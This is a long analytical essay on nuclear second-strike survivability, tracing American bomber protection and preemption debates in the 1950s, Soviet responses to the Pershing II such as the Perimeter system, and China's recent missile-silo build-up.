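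LeMay relied more on superiority. In a statement for a congressional committee that same month, he argued for a force so obviously strong that any enemy would expect to lose (LeMay 1956, *LeMay and the "Airpower Battle"*). RAND answered this kind of argument by pointing out that a single bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many modern jets, so comparing the two air forces before an attack did not show how well either could retaliate afterwards. SAC needed bombers for both superiority and retaliation, but LeMay's standard gave the government much less reason to pay for shelters and spare airfields.

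### Continental defence and the Killian report

Better warning and air defence could protect both cities and bombers. According to the State Department, the National Security Council's Planning Board had produced a continental defence policy, NSC 5408, by mid-February 1954. The programme that followed included the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1955-1956* (Condit, 1992) covers the Chiefs' work on extending the line, including into the Pacific.

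Continental defence was only partly meant to protect the deterrent, since the government would have wanted to defend its cities even if SAC had been invulnerable. The two purposes also called for different warning systems, because a full civilian alert over a few unidentified aircraft would disrupt the country, while sending bombers into the air would do much less harm. In 1956 RAND found that many SAC units still had almost no useful warning, and it wanted the government to extend the radar network to the south and move the bombers well inside it.

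In February 1955, a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Eisenhower its report, *Meeting the Threat of Surprise Attack*. The panel thought the United States was vulnerable but would soon have a very large offensive advantage, and that eventually an attack by either side would lead to the destruction of both. The arguments for preventive war in 1954 had rested on a similar forecast, but the panel recommended improving American forces and intelligence before the advantage disappeared. It called for better warning and urgent work on ballistic missiles, including shorter-range missiles that ships could carry.

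Long-range missiles threatened to make much of this work obsolete. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, concluded that the defences planned for SAC in the 1950s would be useless against a missile that arrived with almost no warning. A missile could cross the Arctic in half an hour, so an evacuation plan that needed an hour could not save the bombers.

### Bombers on alert, submarines and silos

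SAC's main response was ground alert, which kept armed bombers and fuelled tankers ready for immediate take-off, with their crews close by. According to a history by Air Force Global Strike Command, which now runs the American bomber and land-based missile forces, LeMay's staff devised the system to keep an attacker from destroying the force on the ground. They aimed to keep a third of the aircraft on alert.

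SAC also wanted to spread the alert force over more airfields. In October 1956 LeMay agreed that it could use civilian airfields as well as military ones. But U.S. Air Force headquarters replied that the idea went beyond approved objectives and that SAC should not expect money for it before the fiscal 1960 construction programme. So LeMay supported at least this form of protection, and headquarters caused part of the delay.

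By September 1960, a third of SAC's combat-ready strike force was on fifteen-minute alert, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Air Command* (1960). The magazine later reported that SAC had spread the alert force from about forty bases to more than fifty in a year, and that it planned to put no more than one wing of 45 B-47s, or 15 of the larger B-52s, on any base.

The first submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and the first Minuteman missiles became operational in silos in late 1962. Submarines at sea were very hard to find, and silos, though fixed in place, could withstand an explosion that would wreck a parked bomber. Together, these weapons gave the United States a much more secure second strike than it had in the 1950s.

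These protections came too late to explain the rejection of preventive war. NSC 68 had rejected it in April 1950, more than a year before RAND began its study, and Eisenhower approved the final rejection in NSC 5501 nearly six years before the first Polaris patrol. The prospect of protecting their forces may have reassured officials in 1954, but most of the protection did not exist yet. They did have a large lead in bombs and bombers, which more plausibly explains why waiting seemed tolerable.

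### Striking first on warning

SAC also planned to limit the damage from a Soviet attack by destroying Soviet bombers before they took off. In his 1954 lecture, LeMay said the Joint Chiefs had given the highest priority to destroying the Soviet atomic force on the ground, and that this was SAC's most difficult task.

The 1955 briefing by the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group shows why there was pressure to strike first. American forces planned to attack 645 airfields but would leave about 320 emergency airfields untouched. If the Soviet Union launched its bombers first, the American offensive might do little to reduce its atomic capability, and the evaluators called timing "of vital importance". Even if only 5% of Soviet aircraft survived, which they thought improbable, those aircraft could carry 75 weapons to the United States. Striking first might therefore have reduced the damage considerably,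 but it could not reliably disarm the Soviet Union.

LeMay argued for a first strike only when it was clear that the enemy was preparing a surprise attack, according to the publisher's summary of *Winning Armageddon*, a book on his years at SAC. Such a strike would be preemption rather than preventive war, and his position resembled the exception NSC 68 had allowed.

In practice the line may have been less clear. On 15 March 1954 SAC officers presented their war plan to representatives of all the services. *A Smoking Radiating Ruin at the End of Two Hours* (Moore 1954) reported on the briefing for the Navy. According to MacKenzie's *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, one officer asked LeMay how the plan fitted stated national policy. LeMay replied that he was not advocating preventive war, but believed the United States would strike first if pushed far enough into a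 corner. That is a looser condition than evidence of an imminent attack. MacKenzie thinks documents like Moore's disprove the common belief that the United States originally kept nuclear weapons only to retaliate.

RAND considered preemption as an answer to SAC's vulnerability and rejected it in 1956. A president would need time to consult, and the consultations might leak and deprive SAC of surprise. SAC would also need protection while it prepared to attack, because the enemy might strike first. A large force that could not survive an attack would be especially dangerous, because Soviet leaders might conclude that they could win only by striking before it did. The United States also could not count on destroying a Soviet force that had taken similar precautions.

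Even if a president with clear warning would have decided quickly, as LeMay could have argued, a quick decision would have left very little time to check whether the warning was right. Better protection reduced this pressure by letting the president wait, though some of the same preparations also made preemption easier. For example, a bomber that could take off in fifteen minutes could escape an attack or begin one. The American war plan of the early 1960s still included a preemptive option, even though missile submarines were already on patrol.

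## How the Soviet Union answered Pershing II

The American bombers of the 1950s were vulnerable because most sat on a few dozen bases. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had well over a thousand intercontinental missiles, many in hardened silos, and its weak point was the handful of people who could order their use. Soviet leaders feared that Pershing II missiles in West Germany could kill those people before they could act. The Soviet responses included a backup launch system called Perimeter, mobile missiles, new deployments and finally a treaty. Pershing II only partly explains these responses, because work on several of them began years before the first missile arrived.

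### What the Pershing II could reach and destroy

NATO planned to deploy 108 Pershing IIs, each with one warhead. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts the Soviet force in 1985 at 1,398 intercontinental missile launchers. Even if every Pershing II had destroyed one launcher, more than nine-tenths would have survived. Command posts were a more promising target because there were far fewer of them. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces had only about thirty command centres in the mid-1970s. Many of these were too far east for a missile based in West Germany to reach.

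The Pershing II was accurate enough to hit a buried command post. Its steerable warhead compared radar returns from the ground with a stored map of the target area, according to CSIS's *Pershing 2*. This accuracy allowed a smaller explosion. *Dangerously Straining the System* (Maloney 2015) gives a yield of 5 to 80 kilotons, compared with up to 400 for the less accurate Pershing 1a.

In the CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), the head of the agency's arms control staff gave three reasons for Soviet anxiety: the missile's range, its short flight time, and its ability to destroy buried command centres, missile sites and warhead stores. He thought Moscow complained publicly about the first two partly to hide its concern about the third. The Soviet Union had spent years hardening its command centres, and the Pershing II threatened to make that work useless. He also said Soviet planners might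 connect the missile with the new American MX missile and the Carter administration's directive on nuclear targeting, and imagine a crippling first strike.

Whether the Pershing II could reach Moscow is disputed. The city is about 2,000 kilometres from the missile's bases in southern West Germany, and the missile's nominal range was 1,800 kilometres. But the CIA reported that the contractor had originally claimed a potential range of 2,500 kilometres, and that the Soviets knew this. *The Pershing Missile*, published by the contractor's successor, Lockheed Martin, still gives a range of 1,500 miles (about 2,400 kilometres). Maloney also describes a 1978 American review that counted the ability to threaten Moscow as a benefit, although it assumed a range of only 1,150 miles (1,850 kilometres). The deployed missile probably could not reach Moscow, but Soviet planners had a good American source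 for thinking it could and no safe way to find out.

Some Soviet beliefs about the missile were out of date. According to *Pershing II Weapon System*, Warsaw Pact sources said it had a warhead that could burrow into the earth. American engineers had planned one, but it needed underground tests that the Carter administration would not allow.

Estimates of the warning time also differ. The CIA thought that Soviet sites on the Polish border would first see the missile 8 to 10 minutes before impact, and called such a warning essentially useless. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) later attributed a similar figure, about 8 minutes, to Soviet planners. Other accounts, such as The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, give a flight time to Moscow of 5 or 6 minutes. These lower figures are probably wrong, because to cover 2,000 kilometres in 6 minutes a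 missile would have to average 20,000 kilometres an hour, not far below the top speed of an intercontinental missile.

### How a launch order would have reached the missiles

In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig reconstructs the steps that had to come first, mostly from memoirs and interviews:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm, and the command centre of the General Staff checks it.
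2. The duty officer sets up a conference call, probably between the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals. This opens the channels that can carry a launch order, but launches nothing.
4. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decide whether to send the launch order. They could decline, for example after a single explosion that looked like an accident.

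Under this procedure, Soviet leaders only had to agree on the preliminary command within eight minutes, rather than decide on nuclear war. Podvig thinks the threshold for giving that command was fairly low. But they had to live long enough to give it, and if they died after that but before the last step, someone else needed the authority and the means to take it.

Perimeter was meant to provide both. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, was given the job of perfecting it (West Hawaii Today, 2012). According to Beudot's summary of David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which drew on Yarynich's knowledge, three conditions had to be met. The leadership had to have given permission in advance, Perimeter had to have lost contact with the political and military leaders, and its sensors had to have detected signs of a nuclear attack on Soviet soil, such as tremors, flashes, radioactivity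 and a jump in air pressure. If all three conditions held, three duty officers in a spherical bunker deep underground would decide whether to fire the command rockets.

Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, explained that a command rocket would fly for about 30 minutes on a path across the Soviet missile fields and broadcast signals that fired the missiles directly. Even missiles on trucks would have launched without any action by the crews on the ground. The United States had a similar rocket for sending orders to its own missiles, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*.

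The Soviet Union had a practical reason to bypass the crews. In exercises, many officers who received a launch order called headquarters to confirm it, which would be useless if headquarters had been destroyed. But this habit also protected against mistakes. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an alert order to all thirty or so command centres, and Podvig reports that only one obeyed. Perimeter removed this check at the missile sites, which made the judgement of the officers in the bunker much more important.

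American intelligence watched a test of Perimeter on 13 November 1984 but saw nothing remarkable in it. Blair learned what had happened from Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent an activating message to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, in this case a converted SS-20. From space, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in a silo in Kazakhstan. The missile launched 40 minutes after the rocket and flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

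### How automatic Perimeter was

Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest of the apparatus was "totally automated". Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, described a fully automatic counterstrike, like the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Nicholas Thompson's 2009 article in *Wired* said that one man with a launch button made the decision. Hoffman wrote that the duty officers made it.

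These accounts partly describe different stages. Once the order had left the bunker, the rockets and missiles worked without human help, so "automated" fairly describes that stage. It is less clear whether the people in the bunker had a real choice. Yarynich thought they might refuse to launch, because there would be little point "if half the globe is already wiped out". Hoffman suspected that a well-drilled crew would push the button once its checklist was complete. No exercise could have shown which of them was right, because the crew would have known that the war was not real.

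The best evidence that the system was not fully automatic comes from Soviet documents. Podvig finds that officials in the 1980s discussed a mode in which the reserve command post would launch on its own once the conditions were met. They considered switching it on during a "threatening period" and telling the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among Soviet leaders, and the system never operated in this mode. Podvig adds that nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators had, so Hoffman's doubt about the crew remains unresolved.

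Without the announcement, Perimeter could do little to deter a decapitation attack, because American planners who had never heard of it could not take it into account. The Soviet Union did not try to explain the basic principles of its command system to the United States. In the 1980s, therefore, Perimeter could reassure only Soviet leaders.

### Which came first

| Year | Pershing II | Soviet forces |
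|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Development begins | Work on Perimeter begins |
| 1976 | – | First SS-20 unit goes on duty |
| 1977 | Flight tests begin | – |
| 1979 | NATO decides to deploy the missile | – |
| 1983 | First missiles arrive in West Germany | – |
| 1984 | – | Perimeter launches an SS-18 in a test |
| 1985 | – | Perimeter enters service |
| 1987 | The INF Treaty bans the missile | The same treaty bans the SS-20 |

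Work on Perimeter began in the same year as work on the Pershing II, five years before NATO decided to deploy the missile, so fear of it cannot be why the Soviet Union started the project. A better explanation is a choice of strategy in the late 1960s. Rival missile designers were then fighting what insiders called a "small civil war" over what to build, and the government appointed a commission to settle it. According to Podvig, the commission recommended that Soviet forces ride out an attack and then retaliate. This strategy required hardened silos and a command system that would still work after the attack. The engineers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with an asteroid.

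The condition of Soviet leaders may also have mattered. Brezhnev dreaded having to order a retaliatory strike, and Chernenko, who led the country from 1984 to 1985, spent much of that time in hospital. Beudot suggests that Perimeter took some of the burden off such men and covered the gap between one leader's death and the next one's appointment. These problems would have existed without American missiles in Europe.

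The Pershing II may have made Perimeter more urgent, and probably made it more valuable to the leaders who put it into service. But American submarine-launched missiles could already reach Moscow with little more than 15 minutes' warning, so Soviet planners faced the threat of a decapitation strike even without the Pershing II. Nobody has published a Soviet document showing that the Pershing II changed Perimeter's budget or timetable.

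The Pershing II is a slightly better explanation for a change in Soviet launch plans. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving from riding out an attack to launching under attack, which meant firing after the first warheads had exploded but before the rest arrived. It strengthened its missile forces so that a silo could fire even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. The timing fits the Pershing II, but also the general improvement in the accuracy of American missiles. Podvig notes that in the 1970s those missiles had not been accurate enough for a disarming strike, which was one reason the Soviet Union had felt able to ride out an attack before responding.

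### Mobile missiles, submarines and counter-deployments

Cause and effect are similarly hard to separate for mobile missiles. The SS-20 replaced older missiles that stood in fixed groups of four and took two hours to prepare. It travelled on a truck, could fire within minutes and carried three warheads about 5,000 kilometres. Maloney counts 441 of them by 1983, with 1,323 warheads. They were much harder to destroy than the older missiles, but they worried the West Europeans so much that NATO decided to deploy the Pershing II. If the Soviet Union built the SS-20 to survive an attack, it also helped to create a new threat to its own command system.

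The Soviet Union may not have built the missile to help its nuclear forces survive an attack. Maloney cites James Cant, who interviewed former Soviet leaders and concluded that the missile came mainly from momentum in the Soviet weapons industry, and that the military worked out a role for it later.

The mobile intercontinental missiles of the mid-1980s, such as the SS-25, fit the description better, but the Soviet military did not expect most of them to survive. The assumption in one Soviet document that Podvig cites was that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. PFIAB, by contrast, thought Soviet war aims required 6,100 warheads. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the 80 targets were for mobile missiles alone, but they suggest very different ideas of how much retaliation was enough.

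The Soviet navy kept its newer submarines in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. From the 1970s these submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from those waters. The Pershing II could not threaten a submarine under way, but the crew still needed an order to fire. In 1993 Blair reported that Russia was still building command posts deep under the Urals, with hardened antennas for reaching submerged submarines.

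Moscow had first tried to stop the Pershing II politically. It had reason to hope, because a Soviet propaganda campaign had helped persuade President Carter not to deploy the neutron bomb. Miles (2020) recounts in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Soviet officials assured their allies they would prevent this deployment too, and lost credibility when the missiles arrived.

In November 1983 General Secretary Yuri Andropov then announced counter-deployments. The Soviet Union would place shorter-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia and more weapons at sea to threaten the United States. A year earlier, the CIA had foreseen that Moscow would seek either an agreement or a way to put the United States "in an analogous position". The deployments did nothing to protect Soviet leaders, and at most gave Washington and its allies a similar problem and a reason to negotiate.

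### The treaty that removed the missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987, was the only Soviet response that eliminated the Pershing II, the missile Soviet leaders feared most. Perimeter could make retaliation more likely after a decapitation attack, but it could not save the leaders' lives.

In exchange, the Soviet Union gave up its SS-20s. By Maloney's count, these carried about twelve times as many warheads as the 108 Pershing IIs, although the United States also gave up several hundred slower cruise missiles. The fact that Moscow accepted this trade is some evidence that it took the Pershing II seriously. It is weaker evidence that Moscow mainly feared decapitation, because Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West and a lighter military burden.

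As a hedge, arms control was slow and depended on the opponent. The treaty came eight years after NATO's decision and four years after the first missiles arrived, and Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks when the deployment began. Lockheed Martin credits the deployment with bringing them back. Greiner credits the trust that Reagan and Gorbachev developed in each other after a rough start, and stresses how much the result surprised people at the time. The two explanations are compatible, but if Greiner is right, Soviet leaders could not have counted on a treaty in 1983. The treaty also left American submarine missiles in place, which could still reach Moscow in about 15 minutes.

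### RYAN, Able Archer and preemption

While it built these protections, the Soviet Union was also looking for preparations for a surprise American attack through RYAN, an intelligence programme it had set up with its allies. The name comes from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". A government that wants to preempt needs such a programme because it has to know when the enemy is about to fire, but the programme is also useful to a government that means only to retaliate. Leaders who expected eight minutes' warning from radar would want to hear of an attack days earlier, so that they could disperse their forces and get to safety.

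The programme is central to the story that the two sides came close to nuclear war in November 1983, during a NATO command exercise called Able Archer 83. The exercise began after an imagined Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia, Finland, Norway and then West Germany. NATO simulated a response with chemical weapons, then rehearsed nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. According to the story, Soviet officials thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

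PFIAB gave this view its strongest official support in 1990. The National Security Archive (2015) quotes its conclusion that Washington might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The evidence included a suspension of air traffic and a rise in readiness across Soviet forces that ended when the exercise did. According to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, PFIAB also gave weight to reports from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. The CIA had played down the danger in its own review in 1984.

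Miles rejects the story based on archives from across the former Warsaw Pact. He finds that RYAN was "little more than a fledgling research and development project" in 1983 and for years afterwards, so it could hardly have raised an alarm. He also thinks that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise hid a real attack and never considered striking first. Other historians, including Mark Kramer, Raymond Garthoff and Vojtech Mastny, also doubt that there was a near-disaster. In July 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the chief of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Andropov thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to win without fighting.

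Andropov said this more than two years before Able Archer, and he may have become more worried. In June 1983 he told the former American ambassador Averell Harriman that war might come through miscalculation. A leader who fears war by miscalculation has a reason to be careful about striking first.

Fear may also have been stronger among officers than among politicians. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) presents documents about the Soviet military's fear of an American first strike during the exercise, some of which the State Department had removed from its official history. Colonel General Matvei Burlakov, who had commanded Soviet forces in Germany, claimed in a 2005 interview that the Soviet Union planned to strike first with nuclear weapons when tensions began to rise. He recalled that "the military had other ideas", whatever the foreign minister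 might have said.

Maloney, who quotes the interview, also describes a Soviet special forces unit in Hungary assigned to find and destroy Pershing IIs and kill their crews. The unit, which the Soviet army formed long before the missiles arrived, had its own helicopters. It would have been most useful if it attacked before the missiles left their bases, which might have meant before NATO fired.

The evidence from Burlakov and the special forces unit concerns a war in Europe, but Podvig writes that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet defence officials had concluded by the early 1970s that those forces were too dispersed for a first strike to destroy. They had judged such an attack hopeless years before Perimeter was ready, so Perimeter was not the reason the Soviet Union gave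 up on one.

The events of November 1983 are therefore best read as evidence that the Soviet Union feared an attack and took precautions. Its rise in readiness ended when the exercise did, which suggests a defensive purpose. Maloney knows of no evidence that Soviet forces reached the alert level needed for a massive strike. He suspects that the accidents and incidents in the Soviet nuclear forces over the next two years were more dangerous. If so, Soviet attempts to stay ready for an attack may have been riskier than the supposed near-war.

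### Whether Perimeter let leaders wait

Yarynich and another of Thompson's sources, Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. In the *Wired* article, which WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes, Zheleznyakov says the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who knows that the missiles will fire even if he is killed can wait for proof of an attack, instead of having to decide whether to launch while the warning may still be false.

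The reasoning is sound, but Soviet leaders could already wait to some extent. On the night of 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system that had been in service for nine months reported an American missile launch, then several more a few minutes later. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, saw no missiles on the visual display and reported a false alarm. Investigators later blamed software that had misread difficult lighting. Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig considers a catastrophe very unlikely even without him. At most, the leadership could have sent the preliminary command at that point. Perimeter did not enter service until two years later.

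Soviet launch plans in the 1980s also moved in the opposite direction from the one Yarynich and Zheleznyakov describe. While engineers were finishing Perimeter, the military was preparing to fire during an attack instead of after it. Blair has argued that launch on warning, before any explosions confirmed the attack, became central to Soviet strategy as the warning systems improved. Podvig disagrees. He accepts that launch on warning was technically possible, but thinks it would have been extremely risky because the warning systems were so unreliable, and that the procedure still relied on explosions to confirm an attack. Few Soviet documents on the subject are available, and neither Blair's account nor Podvig's suggests that Perimeter made the military plan to wait longer.

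Perimeter also worked only if someone had activated it. Leaders with eight minutes' warning might not have had time to do so, which would have given them reason to activate it early in a crisis, before any alarm. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch rose in a crisis. The system's conditions offered some protection, since a false alarm like the one in September 1983 would not have produced tremors and radioactivity. But a single real explosion and a breakdown in communications might have left the decision with three officers in a bunker.

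How much Perimeter could relieve the pressure to fire early depends on how much retaliation Soviet leaders wanted. Podvig thinks they were content to hit a fairly small number of targets and so never felt that they had to use their missiles or lose them, which would mean there was little pressure to relieve. But if PFIAB was right that they wanted to deliver thousands of warheads, Perimeter relieved only part of the pressure. It could send orders to the missiles that survived an attack, but a leader who wanted to use the others would still have had to fire them before they were destroyed.

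## How China made its missiles harder to destroy

In the early 1980s China could hardly have hit the United States even by firing first, whereas the Soviet Union could probably have fired more than a thousand warheads at it after suffering a surprise attack. China lived with this weakness for decades before it built a larger force that was harder to destroy. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, concluded from Chinese-language sources that China's main concern was whether its missiles would survive American counterforce strikes and get past missile defences. Other analysts think China wants its new missiles for more than protection.

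### A small force aimed mainly at Moscow

China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955, after the Korean War and the first Taiwan Strait crisis had convinced its leaders that they faced nuclear threats. They did not think they needed many. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large". Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador a year later that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. By that standard, a few surviving missiles would be enough to deter an attack.

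In 1965 the Chinese government approved a plan to develop four types of missile in eight years. Three were for targets in the Soviet Union and American bases in Asia and the Pacific, and only the DF-5 was for the continental United States. After border clashes in 1969, the Soviet Union became China's main enemy. Both superpowers considered attacking the Chinese nuclear programme in the 1960s. According to Zhang, Chinese leaders judged their force sufficient in the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and stopped enlarging it. By then the United States was almost an ally, so they had little reason to worry that few of their missiles could reach it.

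China's early missiles burned liquid fuel, which crews normally load shortly before launch, so an attacker might have destroyed them before they took off. China protected them mainly by keeping the size of its arsenal secret and hiding launchers in mountain tunnels. It has continued to dig. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* reports a Pentagon estimate that China has thousands of underground facilities, though many presumably have nothing to do with nuclear missiles.

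Chinese leaders cared even more about controlling their nuclear weapons than about protecting them from attack. According to Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, they kept the warheads in a central depot and the missiles in garrisons around the country. The Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission both had to agree before anyone could put the weapons on alert. This made an accidental or unauthorised launch very unlikely, but an attacker who struck before the warheads reached the missiles could have prevented retaliation without destroying every missile.

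### Missiles on trucks and submarines

A solid-fuelled missile carries its fuel inside it, so a crew can drive it around and fire it quickly. China introduced its first solid-fuelled, road-mobile intercontinental missile, the DF-31, in 2006. With a range of about 7,200 kilometres, it could not reach the continental United States. The DF-31A, introduced in 2007, can reach most of it. By Kristensen and colleagues' count, China now has 104 launchers for the DF-31A and an improved off-road version, and 28 for the DF-41. The DF-41 entered service in 2020 and can carry up to three warheads.

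When the first of these missiles appeared, some scholars expected China to prepare for fighting a nuclear war and to build a much larger arsenal. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* argued that China wanted only assured retaliation, meaning a dependable second strike, which requires missiles that can survive an attack but not necessarily many of them.

China has six missile submarines with 12 launch tubes each, but they have added less protection than one would expect from a fleet that size. By one estimate, the early boats were a hundred times louder than the quietest Russian and American ones, though the later boats are probably quieter. China would therefore probably keep them in protected waters during a war. Their newest missile, the JL-3, has a range of about 10,000 kilometres, which is too short to hit the continental United States from the South China Sea. From the Bohai Sea,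 farther north, it could reach only the northwestern states. The Pentagon has reported "near-continuous" patrols since 2021, but on 8 March 2026 Kristensen and colleagues found all six submarines in satellite images of a naval base and a shipyard.

Cunningham collects three estimates of how well the force would have survived before the recent build-up:

- A Chinese scholar calculated that in 2010 China had a 38% chance of retaliating successfully against the continental United States from its day-to-day alert level. At full alert the chance rose to 90%.
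- Another study found that 10 to 27 warheads would have survived an American disarming strike in 2017 if the force had been at low alert.
- Two American scholars thought China could deliver 10 to 20 warheads to the continental United States if it put its mobile missiles on alert early in a crisis.

Mao would presumably have thought ten warheads plenty. But the 2010 estimate suggests that a mobile force offered reliable protection only if China's leaders sent it out in time, and they were reluctant to release warheads.

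### The American weapons that Chinese strategists feared

More accurate American warheads threatened China's silos and any other fixed site an attacker could find. China also had some reason to think that Washington wanted to be able to destroy its arsenal. Brookings (2019) noted that even under President Obama, the United States avoided describing its relationship with China as mutually assured destruction. It also looked for ways to limit the damage that Chinese missiles could do. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* traces this policy to American alliances. The United States threatens to use nuclear weapons first to defend its allies, and an enemy is more likely to believe the threat if the strike might disarm that enemy.

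Conventional precision weapons might let the United States destroy Chinese missiles without using nuclear weapons. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If it kept that promise strictly, it could lose much of its deterrent in a conventional war without being free to retaliate. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons.

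Missile defence mattered because so few Chinese warheads were likely to survive a first strike. In 2017, a defence that could stop 15 warheads might have stopped most of the survivors. Chinese experts noticed that an American review of missile defence in 2019 discussed more interceptors and weapons in space, and that the United States tested the ship-launched SM-3 interceptor against an intercontinental missile in late 2020. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the American system is not meant to stop Chinese missiles, but Chinese planners could hardly rely on that.

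Better sensors, perhaps helped by AI, threatened to expose China's mobile launchers. Cunningham lists sensing, missile defence and conventional precision strike as the improvements that have led China to change its forces since 2015. The combination was more dangerous to China than any one of them alone, since sensors could find the launchers, accurate weapons could destroy most of them, and interceptors could shoot down the missiles fired from the rest.

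### The silo fields and how full they are

Researchers outside government revealed in 2021 that China was building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. Work had begun in March 2020. The Yumen field has 120 silos, Hami has 110 and Yulin has 90. China is also increasing the number of silos for its old liquid-fuelled DF-5 missiles from 18 to 48. The return to silos was surprising because the Chinese missile force had spent almost thirty years moving away from them.

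The table compares the newest official figures, from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), with independent estimates by Kristensen and colleagues.

| | Pentagon, 2025 | Kristensen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | low 600s through 2024 | about 620 |
| Intercontinental launchers | 550 | 475 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 400 | more than 300 |
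| Silos loaded in the three fields | probably more than 100 | not confirmed |
| Warheads by 2030 | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 feasible but uncertain |

Choi (2026) reported in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also counts 620 warheads. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kristensen also works with the Stockholm institute, and his team can match the Pentagon's total only by assuming that up to 160 warheads are meant for the new silos.

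American forecasts of China's arsenal have also been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put the total in the low 200s. That year the Pentagon expected the stockpile to double within a decade, and it more than doubled in about three years. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) also thinks the Pentagon has a poor record on Chinese nuclear growth.

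The number of loaded silos is the least certain figure. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that his team's satellite images did not show enough to confirm the Pentagon's claim, though the Pentagon may have spies or intercepted messages. Corruption may have slowed the loading. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that some silos had lids that did not work properly. That spring, more than 30 silos at Yumen had covers over them, probably for repairs. In WHMI's *China quietly loads 100 ICBMs new missile silos near Mongolia*, the commentator Gordon Chang suggested another reason, that China is short of money. Construction was still under way at all three fields in 2026, so many silos may be unfinished.

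### How fixed silos can help missiles survive

The main advantage of silos is that each one uses up attacking warheads, although an attacker can see them from space and aim at them years in advance. The Chinese silos stand about three kilometres apart, so one explosion is unlikely to destroy two of them. They are also deeper inland than most Chinese missile bases and beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. An attacker would therefore probably have to use nuclear weapons, which is a much harder decision for a president than a conventional strike.

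An attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo, in case one failed or missed, would need 640 warheads for 320 silos. The New START treaty, which expired in 2026, limited the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, so the attack would have used about 41% of them. The United States would still have had to deal with China's mobile missiles and submarines, and with Russia. Including all 48 planned DF-5 silos would raise the requirement to 736 warheads.

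Some missiles would probably survive even this attack. With the more accurate warheads in Press's calculation, two warheads had about a 96% chance of destroying a hardened silo. If that figure applied to the Chinese silos, whose strength is not public, an average of 13 of the 320 would survive. With the older accuracy, two warheads had a 79% chance, which would leave an average of 67. If the attacker used only one of the more accurate warheads on each silo, about 64 would survive.

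The results change if some silos are empty or if China fires its missiles before the warheads arrive. The table uses the 96% figure throughout.

| Situation | Attacking warheads | Chinese silo missiles left or launched |
|---|---|---|
| All 320 silos loaded, missiles wait | 640 | 13 |
| 100 loaded, attacker cannot tell which and hits all 320 | 640 | 4 |
| 100 loaded, attacker knows which and hits only those | 200 | 4 |
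| 100 loaded, attacker picks 100 silos at random | 200 | 70 |
| All 320 loaded, missiles launch before impact | 640 | 320 |

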